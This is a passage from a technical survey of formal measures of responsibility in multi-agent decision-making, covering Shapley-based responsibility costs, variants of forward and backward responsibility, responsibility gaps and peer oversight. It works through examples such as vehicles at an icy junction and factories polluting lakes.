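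An agent may also have reason to expect other agents to behave sensibly. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, each agent assumes that the others use best-effort strategies too. An algorithm deletes every agent's dominated strategies, then repeats this with the remaining strategies until none is dominated. This would give a driver at a green light a reason to expect the cross traffic to stop, if running a red light is a dominated strategy for the other drivers. But unlike the agents in the earlier models, the driver has to know the others' goals.

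Karimian and colleagues extend the single-agent notions of strategic responsibility to groups and combine them with actual causation, but they focus on assigning responsibility after the event. Most of these approaches use responsibility to rule out or rank strategies, whereas Mu and Najib weigh it against reward.

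## What happens when responsibility is a cost in the agent's utility function?

Mu and Najib let an agent accept some responsibility if the reward is large enough. Let σ be a combination of strategies, one for each agent. The utility of agent i is then

uᵢ(σ) = expected reward of i under σ − λ · Dᵢ(σ)

where Dᵢ(σ) is the agent's degree of responsibility for the undesired event and λ is a number that somebody has to choose. An agent with λ = 0 ignores responsibility, and a higher λ makes it give up more reward to reduce its degree.

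Similar formulas exist for harm to a particular person. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), an agent maximises expected utility minus λ times the expected harm, where λ is its "harm aversion". *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the harm rate, measured against a reference action. Neither formula divides the harm among several agents, which is the main purpose of Mu and Najib's degree.

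*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) gives an earlier version of the idea. It turns the active and passive responsibility of Parker and colleagues into ratios of probabilities. Among the courses of events that lead to the outcome, the active degree is the share of probability that fits the agent's own plan. Among those that avoid the outcome, the passive degree is the share of probability that the agent could have produced while everyone else kept to the plan. The agent's responsibility is a weighted sum of the two degrees, and its utility can be λ₁ times its reward minus λ₂ times this sum. Mu and colleagues suggest reading the weights as norms, with the second term as a sanction.

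Their example has two agents who can each try to catch a ball or leave it to the other. One calculation sets λ₂ to 0, so only rewards matter, and another includes only responsibility. Neither shows an agent trading reward against responsibility. Mu and Najib replaced the ratios in 2026 because the ratios do not guarantee a fair division.

### The 2026 degree

Let v(A) be the lowest probability of the undesired event that the other agents can achieve when the agents in group A keep to their strategies in σ. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value under v, which is the average increase in v when the agent joins the group, taken over all orders of joining.

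In the icy-junction example, two vehicles are on crossing paths and crash unless at least one stops. Braking stops vehicle 1 with probability 0.8 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.4. Suppose neither brakes.

- v(both) = 1, because a crash is certain.
- v(vehicle 1) = 0.6, because vehicle 2 could have braked, which fails with probability 0.6.
- v(vehicle 2) = 0.2, because vehicle 1 could have braked.
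- v(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both could have braked.

With two agents there are two orders of joining, so

D₁ = ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

D₂ = ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Vehicle 1 has the larger share because its brakes are better. If vehicle 2 could always stop, the shares would be 0.4 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2.

Although Mu and Najib call this degree backward, they calculate it from strategies, so agents can use it for planning. It is closer to an average of anticipated responsibility than to a judgment about a particular crash. It also differs from their first definition, a yes-or-no version of contributive responsibility. If only vehicle 1 brakes, no group guarantees a crash, so nobody is responsible under that definition, but vehicle 2 still has a degree of 0.08.

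### Properties that hold and properties that fail

The degrees add up to the difference between the actual probability of harm and the lowest probability that all the agents could have achieved together. At the junction, the degrees are 0.64 and 0.24, which add up to the difference between 1 and 0.12. Agents who contribute equally get equal degrees, and an agent who makes no difference to any group gets 0.

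Mu and Najib also state that an agent's responsibility for a broad outcome is at least as large as its responsibility for a narrower outcome included in it, provided the broad one is avoidable. This is false even for a single agent. Suppose one road is certain to make a driver an hour late, while another has a 0.9 probability of making her a few minutes late and otherwise gets her there on time. If she takes the first road, her degree of responsibility is 1 for being an hour late but only 0.1 for being late at all, because she would probably have been late on the other road too. A penalty on responsibility for being late at all will therefore hardly discourage her from taking the worse road.

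To predict what several such agents will do, Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can increase its utility by changing only its own strategy. Strategies may be random but depend only on the current situation, not on how the agents got there. The method finds strategies that randomise only between actions with equal utility. This is enough if an agent's utility is linear in its action probabilities, which Mu and Najib claim is true whenever the event is of the form "a crash eventually happens" or "the vehicles always stay apart".

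The two vehicles on the two-lane road are a counterexample. Suppose the second vehicle tosses a coin to choose its side. The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is 0 if it always goes right or always goes left. If it also tosses a coin, its degree is ¼, because the second vehicle could have adapted to a fixed choice but not to a coin toss. Two coin tosses satisfy the equations for an equilibrium, although each vehicle would do better by sticking to one side. If one vehicle also gets a large reward for matching the other's choice and the other gets one for not matching, there is no equilibrium.

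The coin toss also matters for whether the utility is coherent. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch and Imai (2026) defend preferences about what would have happened otherwise against the charge of incoherence. They show that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility if each outcome includes a description of what the alternatives would have led to. But under those axioms, a random choice between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The vehicle's utility doesn't meet this requirement, so their defence does not extend to Mu and Najib's degree in general.

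Mu and Najib prove that checking statements about rewards, probabilities and degrees of responsibility is in PSPACE, and so is computing an equilibrium. Mu and colleagues give the same bounds for the 2025 version. These are upper bounds on memory, with no proof that the problems are PSPACE-hard. A program can go through the groups of agents one at a time and reuse its memory, but n agents form 2ⁿ groups, so the direct calculation soon takes too long as the number of agents grows. The equilibrium result also relies on the equations above, so it holds only where the utility is linear.

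### The icy junction with rewards

The utility is linear in Mu and Najib's junction example, so the method should work there. Vehicle 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, while vehicle 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash reduces vehicle 1's payoff by 3 and vehicle 2's by 1. With λ = 10, Mu and Najib report an equilibrium in which vehicle 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.625.

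These numbers do not follow from the paper's definitions. The formula used here for v(both) gives 0 when neither vehicle brakes, but the paper's earlier calculation correctly gives 1. The expected rewards also leave out the cases without a crash. If only vehicle 1 brakes, it gets 3 but has a 0.2 probability of losing 3, for an average of 2.4, while the paper's reward formula gives 0.

The following recalculation is original and does not appear in their paper. It applies their definition of the degree to the payoffs they state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the vehicles brake. A crash happens if both fail to stop, so

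P(crash) = (1 − 0.8x₁)(1 − 0.4x₂)

To get v for each group, replace the braking probability of every vehicle outside it with 1, since braking always reduces the risk:

v(vehicle 1) = 0.6(1 − 0.8x₁)

v(vehicle 2) = 0.2(1 − 0.4x₂)

v(nobody) = 0.12

Putting these into the Shapley formula and simplifying gives

D₁ = (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂)

D₂ = (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁)

With both probabilities at 0, this gives 0.64 and 0.24 again. The four combinations of definite choices are:

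| Who brakes | P(crash) | Reward of vehicle 1 | Reward of vehicle 2 | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only vehicle 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only vehicle 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 | 2.64 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever vehicle 2 does, vehicle 1 gets a higher reward by braking, which also reduces its degree of responsibility to 0. It therefore brakes for any λ ≥ 0.

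Vehicle 2 can take this as given. Its utility is 0.88 if it brakes and 2.8 − 0.08λ if it does not. It brakes if

0.88 > 2.8 − 0.08λ, that is, if λ > 1.92/0.08 = 24.

When λ is below 24, the only equilibrium is for vehicle 1 to brake and vehicle 2 to drive on, with a crash probability of 0.2. Above 24, both brake and the probability falls to 0.12. At exactly 24, vehicle 2 is indifferent between braking and driving on. Mu and Najib set λ to 10, so the crash probability in the correct equilibrium is 0.2. The strategies they report as an equilibrium would lead to a crash half the time.

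The threshold also shows what λ means. Braking reduces vehicle 2's reward by two units and lowers the probability of a crash by 0.08, so it is worthwhile only if vehicle 2 treats a crash as a loss of more than 2/0.08 = 25 units. Damage to vehicle 2 already accounts for 1 unit, so the responsibility term has to add more than 24.

The less capable vehicle gets the smaller share and therefore the weaker incentive. If vehicle 2 could always stop, a λ of 9 would be enough to make it brake. Its incentive also depends on how reliable the other vehicle is. If vehicle 1's brakes worked with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, vehicle 2's braking would lower the probability of a crash by only 0.02, and the threshold would rise to 99. Whether this is a flaw depends on the value of preventing a crash. Vehicle 2 may be right to drive on if a crash would only dent some metal, but if a crash would kill people,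 λ has to be very large before a vehicle that can do little to prevent it will brake.

### A price, a limit or a priority

The number λ is an exchange rate between reward and responsibility, so it can be interpreted only if the units of both are known. If somebody doubles all the payoffs, vehicle 2's threshold doubles to 48, although the danger is the same. λ also depends on how responsibility is measured. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares three measures, based on the number of possible courses of events, their total probability, and the growth in their number over time. The three give different results on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a λ chosen for one can't simply be used with another.

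A designer could instead set a limit on vehicle 2's degree of responsibility and let it maximise its reward within that limit. Another option is a lexical priority, under which the vehicle first makes its degree as low as possible and considers its reward only to break ties. Given that vehicle 1 brakes, the rules lead to different behaviour:

| Rule for vehicle 2 | Probability that it brakes | P(crash) |
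|---|---|---|
| Cost with λ below 24 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cost with λ above 24 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Degree of at most 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Lexical priority for a low degree | 1 | 0.12 |

No value of λ reliably produces the third row. At exactly 24, braking half the time is optimal, but so is never braking. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a similar jump in the training of neural networks. In its simplest example, any coefficient below 1 makes the optimiser ignore a requirement, and any coefficient above 1 makes it overshoot the requirement, which greatly reduces performance. No coefficient yields the best solution that just meets the requirement. In another example, the requirement was to remove at least half of a network's parameters, and it took seven full training runs with different coefficients to get close enough.

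Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a limit makes it easier to hold designers to account. Anyone can check whether a degree of responsibility is at most 0.04, and raising the limit to 0.1 clearly relaxes it. Lowering λ from 30 to 20 looks like routine tuning, but it makes vehicle 2 stop braking. Changing the rewards can have the same effect with λ unchanged. If arriving quickly became worth 30 to vehicle 2 instead of 3, λ would have to exceed 361.5 to make it brake, whereas the limit would still require it to brake half the time.

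*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) simulated rescue robots that lost time by crossing a hazardous area. Robots without a rule against crossing still crossed, while those with the rule never did. One type with the rule also completed more of its assigned rescues than a type whose only goal was those rescues, 81% against 73%, because it avoided the delays. A larger time penalty might have kept the robots without the rule out too, so the result mainly shows that a penalty doesn't guarantee avoidance unless someone has checked that it is large enough.

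Limits have their own problem, which is that there may be no way to meet them. No strategy at the junction can bring the probability of a crash below 0.12, so a vehicle with a limit of 0.1 needs some further instruction. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine all three approaches. Their planner sorts possible paths into four levels of validity, partly according to a maximum acceptable risk, and always chooses from the highest level available. Among valid paths, it minimises a weighted sum of risk, travel time and discomfort. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. They stress that a vehicle has to accept some residual risk, because otherwise it would never move, which is a good reason not to give safety absolute priority at every level. (Their formula also contains a responsibility term, but it concerns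 *other* road users. The planner gives somewhat less weight to risks for people who created the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.)

In Mu and Najib's method, the user can also set a limit, such as a crash probability of at most 0.15, and the method keeps only the equilibria that meet it. But the limit doesn't give the agents any new reason to meet it. With λ = 10, the only equilibrium has a crash probability of 0.2, so the method finds none that meets the limit. In their 2025 paper, Mu and colleagues suggest "repairing" such systems with explicit norms or different rewards, but leave this to future work.

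### Why not just penalise the harm?

A simpler utility function would subtract λ times the probability of a crash, without using groups or shares. For a single agent, the two designs always lead to the same choice, because the degree of responsibility is then the probability of harm minus a fixed minimum, as is expected backward responsibility under pure risk. The two designs also give the same result at the icy junction, where vehicle 2 starts to brake at λ = 24.

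A penalty on the harm and a responsibility cost can differ in size even when they lead to the same choices. With λ = 10, vehicle 1 receives a harm penalty of 2 for the remaining risk of 0.2, although it is already braking, but its responsibility cost is 0. This difference matters if the penalty is a real fine and the owner can keep the vehicle at home, or if a surgeon can turn patients away. A surgeon penalized for every death has a reason to refuse the sickest patients, while one penalized only for avoidable risk does not, as long as the calculation starts once she has accepted the patient.

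The choices themselves can differ when several agents have to act together. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study a game in which four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level, and succeed if at least m of them choose the lower one. Their version of Shapley blame measures how much the team's performance could have improved. It equals Mu and Najib's degree if performance is simply the probability of avoiding harm. Take a single round, count failure as the harm, and suppose all four agents are on the upper level. The benefit to one agent of moving down alone, before any cost of moving, is:

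| Agents needed on the lower level | Penalty on the harm | Responsibility cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | λ/4 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 0 | λ/4 |

The best argument for including responsibility in the utility function is that it can remove an equilibrium in which the agents always fail. If success takes two or more agents, one moving alone achieves nothing, so a penalty on the harm gives no agent a reason to move first. All four staying put can then be an equilibrium. Under the responsibility cost, an agent that moves down reduces its degree of responsibility from ¼ to 0 because it no longer contributes to the failure. If λ/4 is more than the cost of moving, all four staying put is no longer an equilibrium.

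The first row is an argument against it. When one agent could prevent the harm alone, the responsibility cost gives that agent only a quarter of the incentive, and with a hundred agents it would give a hundredth. The degree of responsibility is lower because the others could also have acted, but their ability to help doesn't benefit the victim if they aren't going to use it.

A responsibility cost can even favour the more dangerous option. Suppose a car can cross a junction or take an icy detour. The detour leads to a crash with probability 0.4. Crossing would be perfectly safe if a certain lorry driver obeyed the stop sign, but he never does, so it leads to a crash with probability 0.5. The car should take the detour. Its degree of responsibility, however, is

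- ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.05 if it crosses, and
- ½(0.4 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0.4) = 0.2 if it takes the detour.

The car reduces the total responsibility from 0.5 to 0.4 by taking the safer route, but its own share quadruples because the lorry driver can no longer do anything about the danger.

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this type of problem is hard to avoid. They call a blame measure performance-monotonic if an agent never gets more blame for a strategy that does at least as well, given what the others do. They prove that no measure can have this property and also assign total blame equal to the avoidable loss, blame equal contributors equally, and assign no blame to agents who make no difference. In one of their experiments, an agent could override another agent's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when it had a correct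 model of the other agent and responded optimally.

One alternative in the paper, marginal contribution, blames an agent for how much it could have improved the result if everyone else had acted the same. This is performance-monotonic, but as a cost it leads to exactly the same choices as a penalty on the harm, for the same reason as with a single agent. So when two agents are needed, it also gives neither a reason to go first. The paper's own proposal, average participation, divides each group's avoidable loss equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages over groups. The total blame never exceeds the avoidable loss, but the method is performance-monotonic only when a change of strategy doesn't change which agents can make a difference.

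All these calculations also require the agent to know the others' strategies. If it knows only a set of strategies they might plausibly be using, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest assigning the lowest blame consistent with any strategy in the set, so that nobody is blamed more than they deserve. This is a reasonable safeguard for someone on trial, but using that minimum as a cost in planning could reduce the agent's incentive to be careful when it knows least about the others.

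A designer can also subtract both κ times the probability of harm and λ times the degree of responsibility from the agent's utility. The four agents then still have a reason to go first. The car takes the detour if 0.1κ is greater than 0.15λ, so κ has to be more than 1.5 times λ.

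## Can an agent lower its responsibility without making the harm less likely?

A car that minimises its share of responsibility may choose the more dangerous route, because most of the blame then falls on a lorry driver who was never going to stop. Agents can also lower their responsibility by giving up their power over the outcome, by not finding out what their actions will do, or by splitting a decision among several people. Some responsibility measures are less vulnerable to these tactics than others, and the result often depends on how early the game tree begins.

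### Giving up the decision

Suppose that when the passer-by first sees the drowning stranger, she can also get on a bus and leave for good. Under all four graded variants, her plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Probability of death | Forward responsibility still to come | Backward responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get on the bus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hesitate, then help | 0.3 | 1 if she gets a second chance | 0.3 |

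An agent that tries only to keep its future forward responsibility low is indifferent between rescuing the stranger and getting on the bus, since both leave it with nothing to decide. It even prefers getting on the bus to hesitating and then helping, although the latter would probably save the stranger. Its backward responsibility, by contrast, is 0 if it rescues the stranger and 1 if it gets on the bus.

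Heitzig and Hiller show that under variants 1 to 3, taking an option away from a fully informed agent never increases its forward responsibility at that point. So an agent can often lower its responsibility by destroying its own options. A doctor on call who gets drunk has no forward responsibility when the phone rings, because she can no longer drive to the patient. Starting the tree early enough to include the drinking fixes this. If a patient will need her with a known probability of 0.1 and will die without her, her forward responsibility for getting drunk is 0.1 under all four variants. If nobody can justify a probability for the call, it is 1 under variants 2 to 4 but 0 under variant 1, because the phone might not ring.

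Forward responsibility is more useful as a measure of how much care a choice deserves. Heitzig and Hiller justify variant 3's version on the grounds that the more a group might influence the probability of harm, the more careful it has to be. A hospital could use such a number to decide which decisions need a second opinion, but it shouldn't try to reduce the number. Variant 3's forward value depends only on the range of probabilities that the agent can bring about, so it would stay the same if a modeller marked the stranger's *survival* as the undesired event. The value cannot serve as a goal because it is the same for a rescuer and a murderer.

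Careful thought also takes time, and the stranger may drown while the passer-by thinks. If a modeller includes thinking as an action, it gets a similar score to hesitating, so a high value for forward-looking responsibility can be a reason to decide quickly as well as carefully.

### Choosing not to know

In the 1970s climate problem, humanity has to guess whether heating up the Earth would prevent a disaster or cause one. Heitzig and Hiller's second version of the tree lets it find out first. They report backward values for strict causation and variants 2 and 3, and the others follow from their formulas:

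| | Strict causation | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding out is impossible* | | | | | |
| Right guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Finding out is possible* | | | | | |
| Declines, right guess | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Declines, wrong guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds out, right action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds out, wrong action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

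In the first tree, variant 2 assigns no responsibility even for a wrong guess, because in the worst case disaster was certain either way. Heitzig and Hiller admit that this might look like a reward for ignorance. In the second tree, choosing not to find out already gives a score of 1, so humanity bears full responsibility even if it then guesses correctly.

Variant 3 gives the same totals for the second tree but assigns the fault to a different choice. Declining scores 0, because a right guess is still possible, and the guess itself scores 1. Variant 4 then subtracts this 1 as unavoidable, leaving 0. It therefore excuses an agent that made sure it had no better option, just as it would if the agent had never had one.

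The problem gets worse if finding out carries any risk. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that disaster becomes unavoidable during the research. Under variant 4, humanity scores 0.01 if it does the research and acts on it, and 0 if it stays ignorant and guesses. To minimise its negligence, it would have to guess, which raises the worst-case probability of disaster from 0.01 to 1. Scoring whole strategies solves this, because "find out, then act accordingly" has a maximum shortfall of 0.01, while every strategy without the research has a maximum shortfall of 1. Parker, Grandi and Lorini's responsibility-minimising strategies rely on comparisons of this kind, although their model has no probabilities.

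Another person can replace nature in this tree. If one of the two friends who forgot to set a meeting place can phone the other, not phoning is like declining to find out. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that voters are more responsible if they could have coordinated or informed themselves but didn't.

Humanity now knows which danger is real, but Heitzig and Hiller remark that climate sceptics still claim to be at a point in the tree where nobody knows. If the sceptics were right, humanity's forward responsibility under variant 2 could be 0 instead of 1. No formula for responsibility can settle this dispute, because it is about which tree is correct.

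#### Ambiguity monotonicity

Heitzig and Hiller also propose a condition on forward responsibility that they call ambiguity monotonicity. Removing a possibility at an ambiguity node must not increase forward responsibility at any remaining decision. Otherwise, an agent might have an incentive to keep things ambiguous.

Only variant 3 meets this condition. Removing a possibility eliminates some scenarios but doesn't change the agent's influence in the others, so the agent's maximum influence can't rise.

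The other variants fail in the case of a doctor who has to give a dying patient one of two untested drugs. Each drug either cures the patient or does nothing, and nobody can justify assigning probabilities to these outcomes. Neither choice is better, so the doctor's forward responsibility is 0 under variants 1, 2 and 4. If we remove the possibility that the first drug does nothing, choosing the second becomes a needless gamble, and her forward responsibility rises to 1 under variants 2 and 4. Under variant 1, it rises to 1 if we instead remove the possibility that the first drug cures. Under variant 3, it is 1 in all three cases.

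Under variants 2 and 4, a doctor who wants little forward responsibility therefore has a reason to leave the test results unread. But people often acquire duties by learning things, as when someone hears a cry for help, so it is not absurd in itself for reading the results to increase the doctor's forward responsibility. The increase creates a bad incentive only for agents that try to minimise forward responsibility, which they should not do anyway.

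#### Culpable ignorance

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to blame people for what they do in ignorance that they could have avoided. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith separated two acts in such cases. The first, which she called the benighting act, is failing to find something out, as when a doctor does not read a warning about a drug. The second is unknowingly doing harm, as when the doctor later prescribes the drug. Variant 2 puts all the responsibility on the first act, variant 3 puts it all on the second, and variant 4 puts none on either.

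Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that a person who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and that this blame must go back to something she did knowing it was wrong. Since people who neglect to inform themselves rarely believe they are doing wrong, he concluded that people are blameworthy much less often than we suppose. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that a person can be blamed for her ignorance if we could reasonably have expected her to know better, for example if she was ignorant out of laziness or arrogance.

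Variant 2 handles the case on which Zimmerman and FitzPatrick can agree, in which an agent sees that it could find out, knows that it ought to, and decides not to. They disagree about the doctor who never thought that there might be a warning. If the tree contains only the actions that she reasonably believes she has, and "read the warning" is not among them, variant 2 has no benighting act to count. Zimmerman could accept that, but FitzPatrick would ask whether she should have thought of it.

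### When every option carries blame

If humanity cannot find out which danger is real, neither variant 3 nor variant 4 helps it choose, because each gives both options the same score. Variant 4 excuses the least bad option, but here both options are equally bad.

Variant 4 is more useful when one option is less bad. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a voting method in which each voter names a favourite and a consensus option. If all voters name the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the favourite on one randomly drawn ballot wins. For a bloc of 20 among 100 voters, variant 3 gives a score of 0.8 even if nobody in the bloc names the harmful option U as a favourite. This is because the other 80 might all name U as their favourite but agree on a consensus option that the bloc failed to name, and the bloc could not have known which one. If all 20 also name U as their favourite, the score is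 1. Variant 4 subtracts the unavoidable 0.8, so the two scores become 0 and 0.2. Both variants rank the ballots in the same order, but variant 4 also shows how much of the score the bloc could have avoided.

As in the deer example, randomising can lower the score. If humanity can build a machine that either heats up the Earth or doesn't, depending on a fair coin toss, using it has a maximum shortfall of 0.5, and choosing directly becomes negligent to degree 0.5 under variant 4. Yet for anyone who thinks the two dangers are equally likely, the probability of disaster is 0.5 whether humanity uses the machine or chooses directly. The machine lowers the score only if it acts on the toss automatically. If humanity looks at the coin and then decides, it faces the original choice again, with a score of 1 under variant 3.

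An agent can also lower its negligence by acquiring options that it does not use. Suppose the doctor with the dying patient has only one untested drug, which she can give or withhold. The patient is certain to die without it, so giving it can't make things worse, and she scores 1 under variant 4 for withholding it. If she also has the second untested drug, each of her three options has a maximum shortfall of 1, because either drug might fail where the other would have worked. She then scores 0 under variant 4 whichever option she chooses, including letting the patient die untreated.

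This example contradicts Heitzig and Hiller on three points. They say that variant 4 counts a strategy as negligent if an undominated strategy dominates it. They also conjecture that, in all variants, removing an option the agent didn't use never increases its backward responsibility, but removing the second drug raises the doctor's score for doing nothing from 0 to 1. Her forward responsibility also rises from 0 to 1, which they claim cannot happen in variant 4. Parker and colleagues' recommendation avoids the problem because it requires a strategy that minimises worst-case regret and that no other strategy dominates. Giving either drug meets both conditions, and doing nothing does not.

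### Splitting a decision among several agents

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* gives an example with three factories and three lakes. Each factory has to dump its waste into one of the two lakes next to it, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. The factories decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did. A company that controls the second and third factories can always save the fish, so it is responsible whenever any die. If the company sells one of the two factories and all three decide separately, the fish are no safer, but nobody is responsible in four of the six ways in which they can die.

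Pavel Naumov and his co-authors call a void for individuals a responsibility gap. Diffusion of responsibility means that several individuals are responsible for the same outcome. They use the counterfactual test from the clemency case, which asks whether an agent ever had a strategy that was certain to prevent the outcome. They take it from a principle that Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. (Frankfurt himself argued against the principle.)

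The responsibility gap in the lakes example depends on the requirement that an agent be certain. If the first two factories choose lakes in a way that guarantees some fish will die, the second factory made a mistake that the first did not. The second factory would score 1 under variants 1, 3 and 4. It is not responsible here only because it could never be sure what the third factory would do.

#### Gaps, diffusion and dictators

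*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* describes a dean who can decide a question alone but passes it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No member can guarantee either result, so none is responsible. But the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided the opposite herself. She would avoid responsibility only if the rules had sent the question straight to the committee. If she wrote those rules, a modeller should start the tree when she writes them.

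The paper's main theorem generalises the example. In an elected dictatorship, every path to an outcome passes through a point where one agent can force either a Yes or a No. This agent can differ from path to path. If all agents know what happened in earlier steps and the only results are Yes and No, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gaps because the agent who could force either result could have prevented the actual one. The theorem fails with three possible results, because an agent may then be able to block any single result without being able to force one.

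The definition of responsibility also needs to change when agents lack information. Someone who unknowingly draws the short straw could have won by picking another, but he can hardly be blamed for not doing so. Agents should therefore be responsible only if they knew *how* to prevent the outcome. If every path has an agent who knows how to force each result, there are no responsibility gaps. If there are no gaps, every path has an agent who knows how to force one result and has a winning strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing which strategy that is. Neither statement holds in reverse.

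Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a similar theorem for procedures in which agents take turns and see all earlier moves. If no outcome has two responsible agents, the procedure is an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start. This holds for two agents and two results because if one agent cannot force a Yes, the other can force a No, and likewise with the results swapped. So either one agent can force both results, or both agents can force the same result. In the second case, both could have prevented the opposite result, so both are responsible when it occurs.

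Responsibility can be diffused even when there is a dictator. In the United States, Congress can reject a bill or pass it over a veto, so it is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's model. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

#### Choosing the order

The gap theorem looks discouraging because it requires a responsible person for every result, good or bad. Under the American rule for launching nuclear missiles, the President gives the order and two officers turn their keys at the same time. Each of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if a launch happens. If the President doesn't order a launch, nobody is responsible for the missiles staying put, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch. Someone who worries only about launches has no reason to care about this gap.

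*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) therefore requires a responsible agent only when harm occurs. In its model, each agent acts once, in a fixed order. At a salsa competition, Ann and at least one of her two male partners, Bob and Charles, must wear the same colour, or the team is disqualified. If all three choose separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, each man can match her, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible. Having agents act in order doesn't always help, as the clemency board and the Governor showed, and it can't remove diffusion that already exists when everyone acts at once.

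One of Jiang and Naumov's lemmas implies that if both problems are ruled out, so that every harm has exactly one responsible agent, then every path to harm includes a point where a single agent's action settles the result. Ann is that agent when she chooses last. If the result were still open after that agent's action, a later agent could also have been able to prevent the harm. A procedure that always makes exactly one agent responsible therefore leaves nobody able to correct that agent's mistake.

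Checking a procedure is hard when it is given as a logical formula instead of a full tree. To show that there are no gaps, one must show that for *every* harmful course of events *there is* an agent with an alternative action that would have prevented the harm for *every* later choice of the others. The problem is Π₃-complete, where 3 is the number of alternating quantifiers ("every", "there is", "every"). Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. Surprisingly, checking for gaps and diffusion together is also Π₂-complete. Shi found a polynomial-time test for gaps when the whole tree is written out, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the formula.

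#### Responsibility for the gap

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) develops Shi's method for closing responsibility gaps. An agent has second-order responsibility if nobody is responsible for the harm in the ordinary sense and this agent could have ensured that somebody was. If a conference's programme chair assigns nobody to review a paper, no reviewer is at fault for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is at fault.

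Suppose factories A, B and C each decide, in that order, whether to dump 20 kg of a pollutant into a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If A holds back and B and C both dump, neither B nor C could have saved the fish alone. A group measure would hold B and C responsible together. Under the higher-order account, only B is responsible, because if B had held back, C would have been clearly at fault for any deaths. If A dumps, nobody has first-order or second-order responsibility, but A has third-order responsibility.

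If n agents each act once, the gap is always empty by order n. Shi's more general result guarantees this only by order 2ⁿ − 1 when applied to such procedures with two actions per agent. Checking whether orders up to d are enough is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order adds one existential and one universal quantifier to the condition being checked.

The verdicts in the river example are sensible, but the reasons for them are strange. A is responsible for the dead fish because it could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for the lack of a responsible party. Most people would instead blame A for poisoning the river. Strict causation and variants 1, 3 and 4 give A a score of 1 for that reason. If A holds back, they give B a score of 1 and C a score of 0.

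#### Peer oversight

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* treats shared responsibility as a goal. A procedure has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents. One-oversight rules out responsibility gaps, and two-oversight requires the diffusion of responsibility that the other papers treat as a problem. Sharing responsibility allows one agent to fail without causing harm. If k + 1 agents could each have prevented the harm, k agents cannot cause it by conspiring.

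The paper's second example has six factories, and a lake's fish die only if four loads end up in that lake. A single AI system that controls all six factories can avoid this but may be unreliable. If one system controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either system can save all the fish on its own by spreading its three loads evenly over the lakes. Fish die only if both systems fail, and then both are responsible.

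The main theorem is that if some division of control achieves k-oversight, then k agents are enough to achieve it. The proof ranks every decision point, roughly by how many avoidable mistakes still separate it from inevitable harm. Agent 1 controls all the points of rank 1, agent 2 those of rank 2, and so on up to k. A single step can lower the rank by at most 1, and some available step always keeps it from falling. Harm therefore requires a mistake by every agent, and any one of them can prevent it by never letting the rank fall at its own points. Given the full diagram of the procedure, an algorithm can compute the ranks and divide control in polynomial time. The rank of the starting point also limits the level of oversight that any division can achieve. That rank is 1 for the three factories, so no division of control among them achieves two-oversight.

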